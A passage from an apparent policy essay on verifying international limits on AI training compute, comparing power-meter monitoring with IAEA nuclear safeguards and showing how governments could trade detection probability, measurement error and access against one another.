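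More precise monitoring might not settle the dispute, because for compute it often requires more access to secrets. A nuclear plant operator can buy a better scale without revealing much, but the tightest limit that Kimpson and colleagues got from a power meter depended on re-running the compute operator's work. Daley describes a loop in which fear of espionage restricts access, and the resulting uncertainty leads opponents to demand more access.

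An agreement on AI compute should still include these numbers. The IAEA's 5% false-alarm probability and 90 to 95% detection probability were also judgments, and outsiders such as Miller used them to show what inspectors could not detect at a large plant. Without a stated goal, supporters of an agreement can always claim that the monitoring is adequate, while critics can point to some smaller violation that would go undetected. Fixed numbers could become obsolete or give a false impression of precision, but regular reviews and published error ranges would reduce both risks.

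A government can also use these numbers to make a specific demand for better monitoring. If it considers the 61% detection probability at the example site too low and wants 95%, it can ask for a measurement error of 2.9% and grant the access this requires. Alternatively, it can raise the goal quantity to 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP or accept an alarm in 39% of honest balances.
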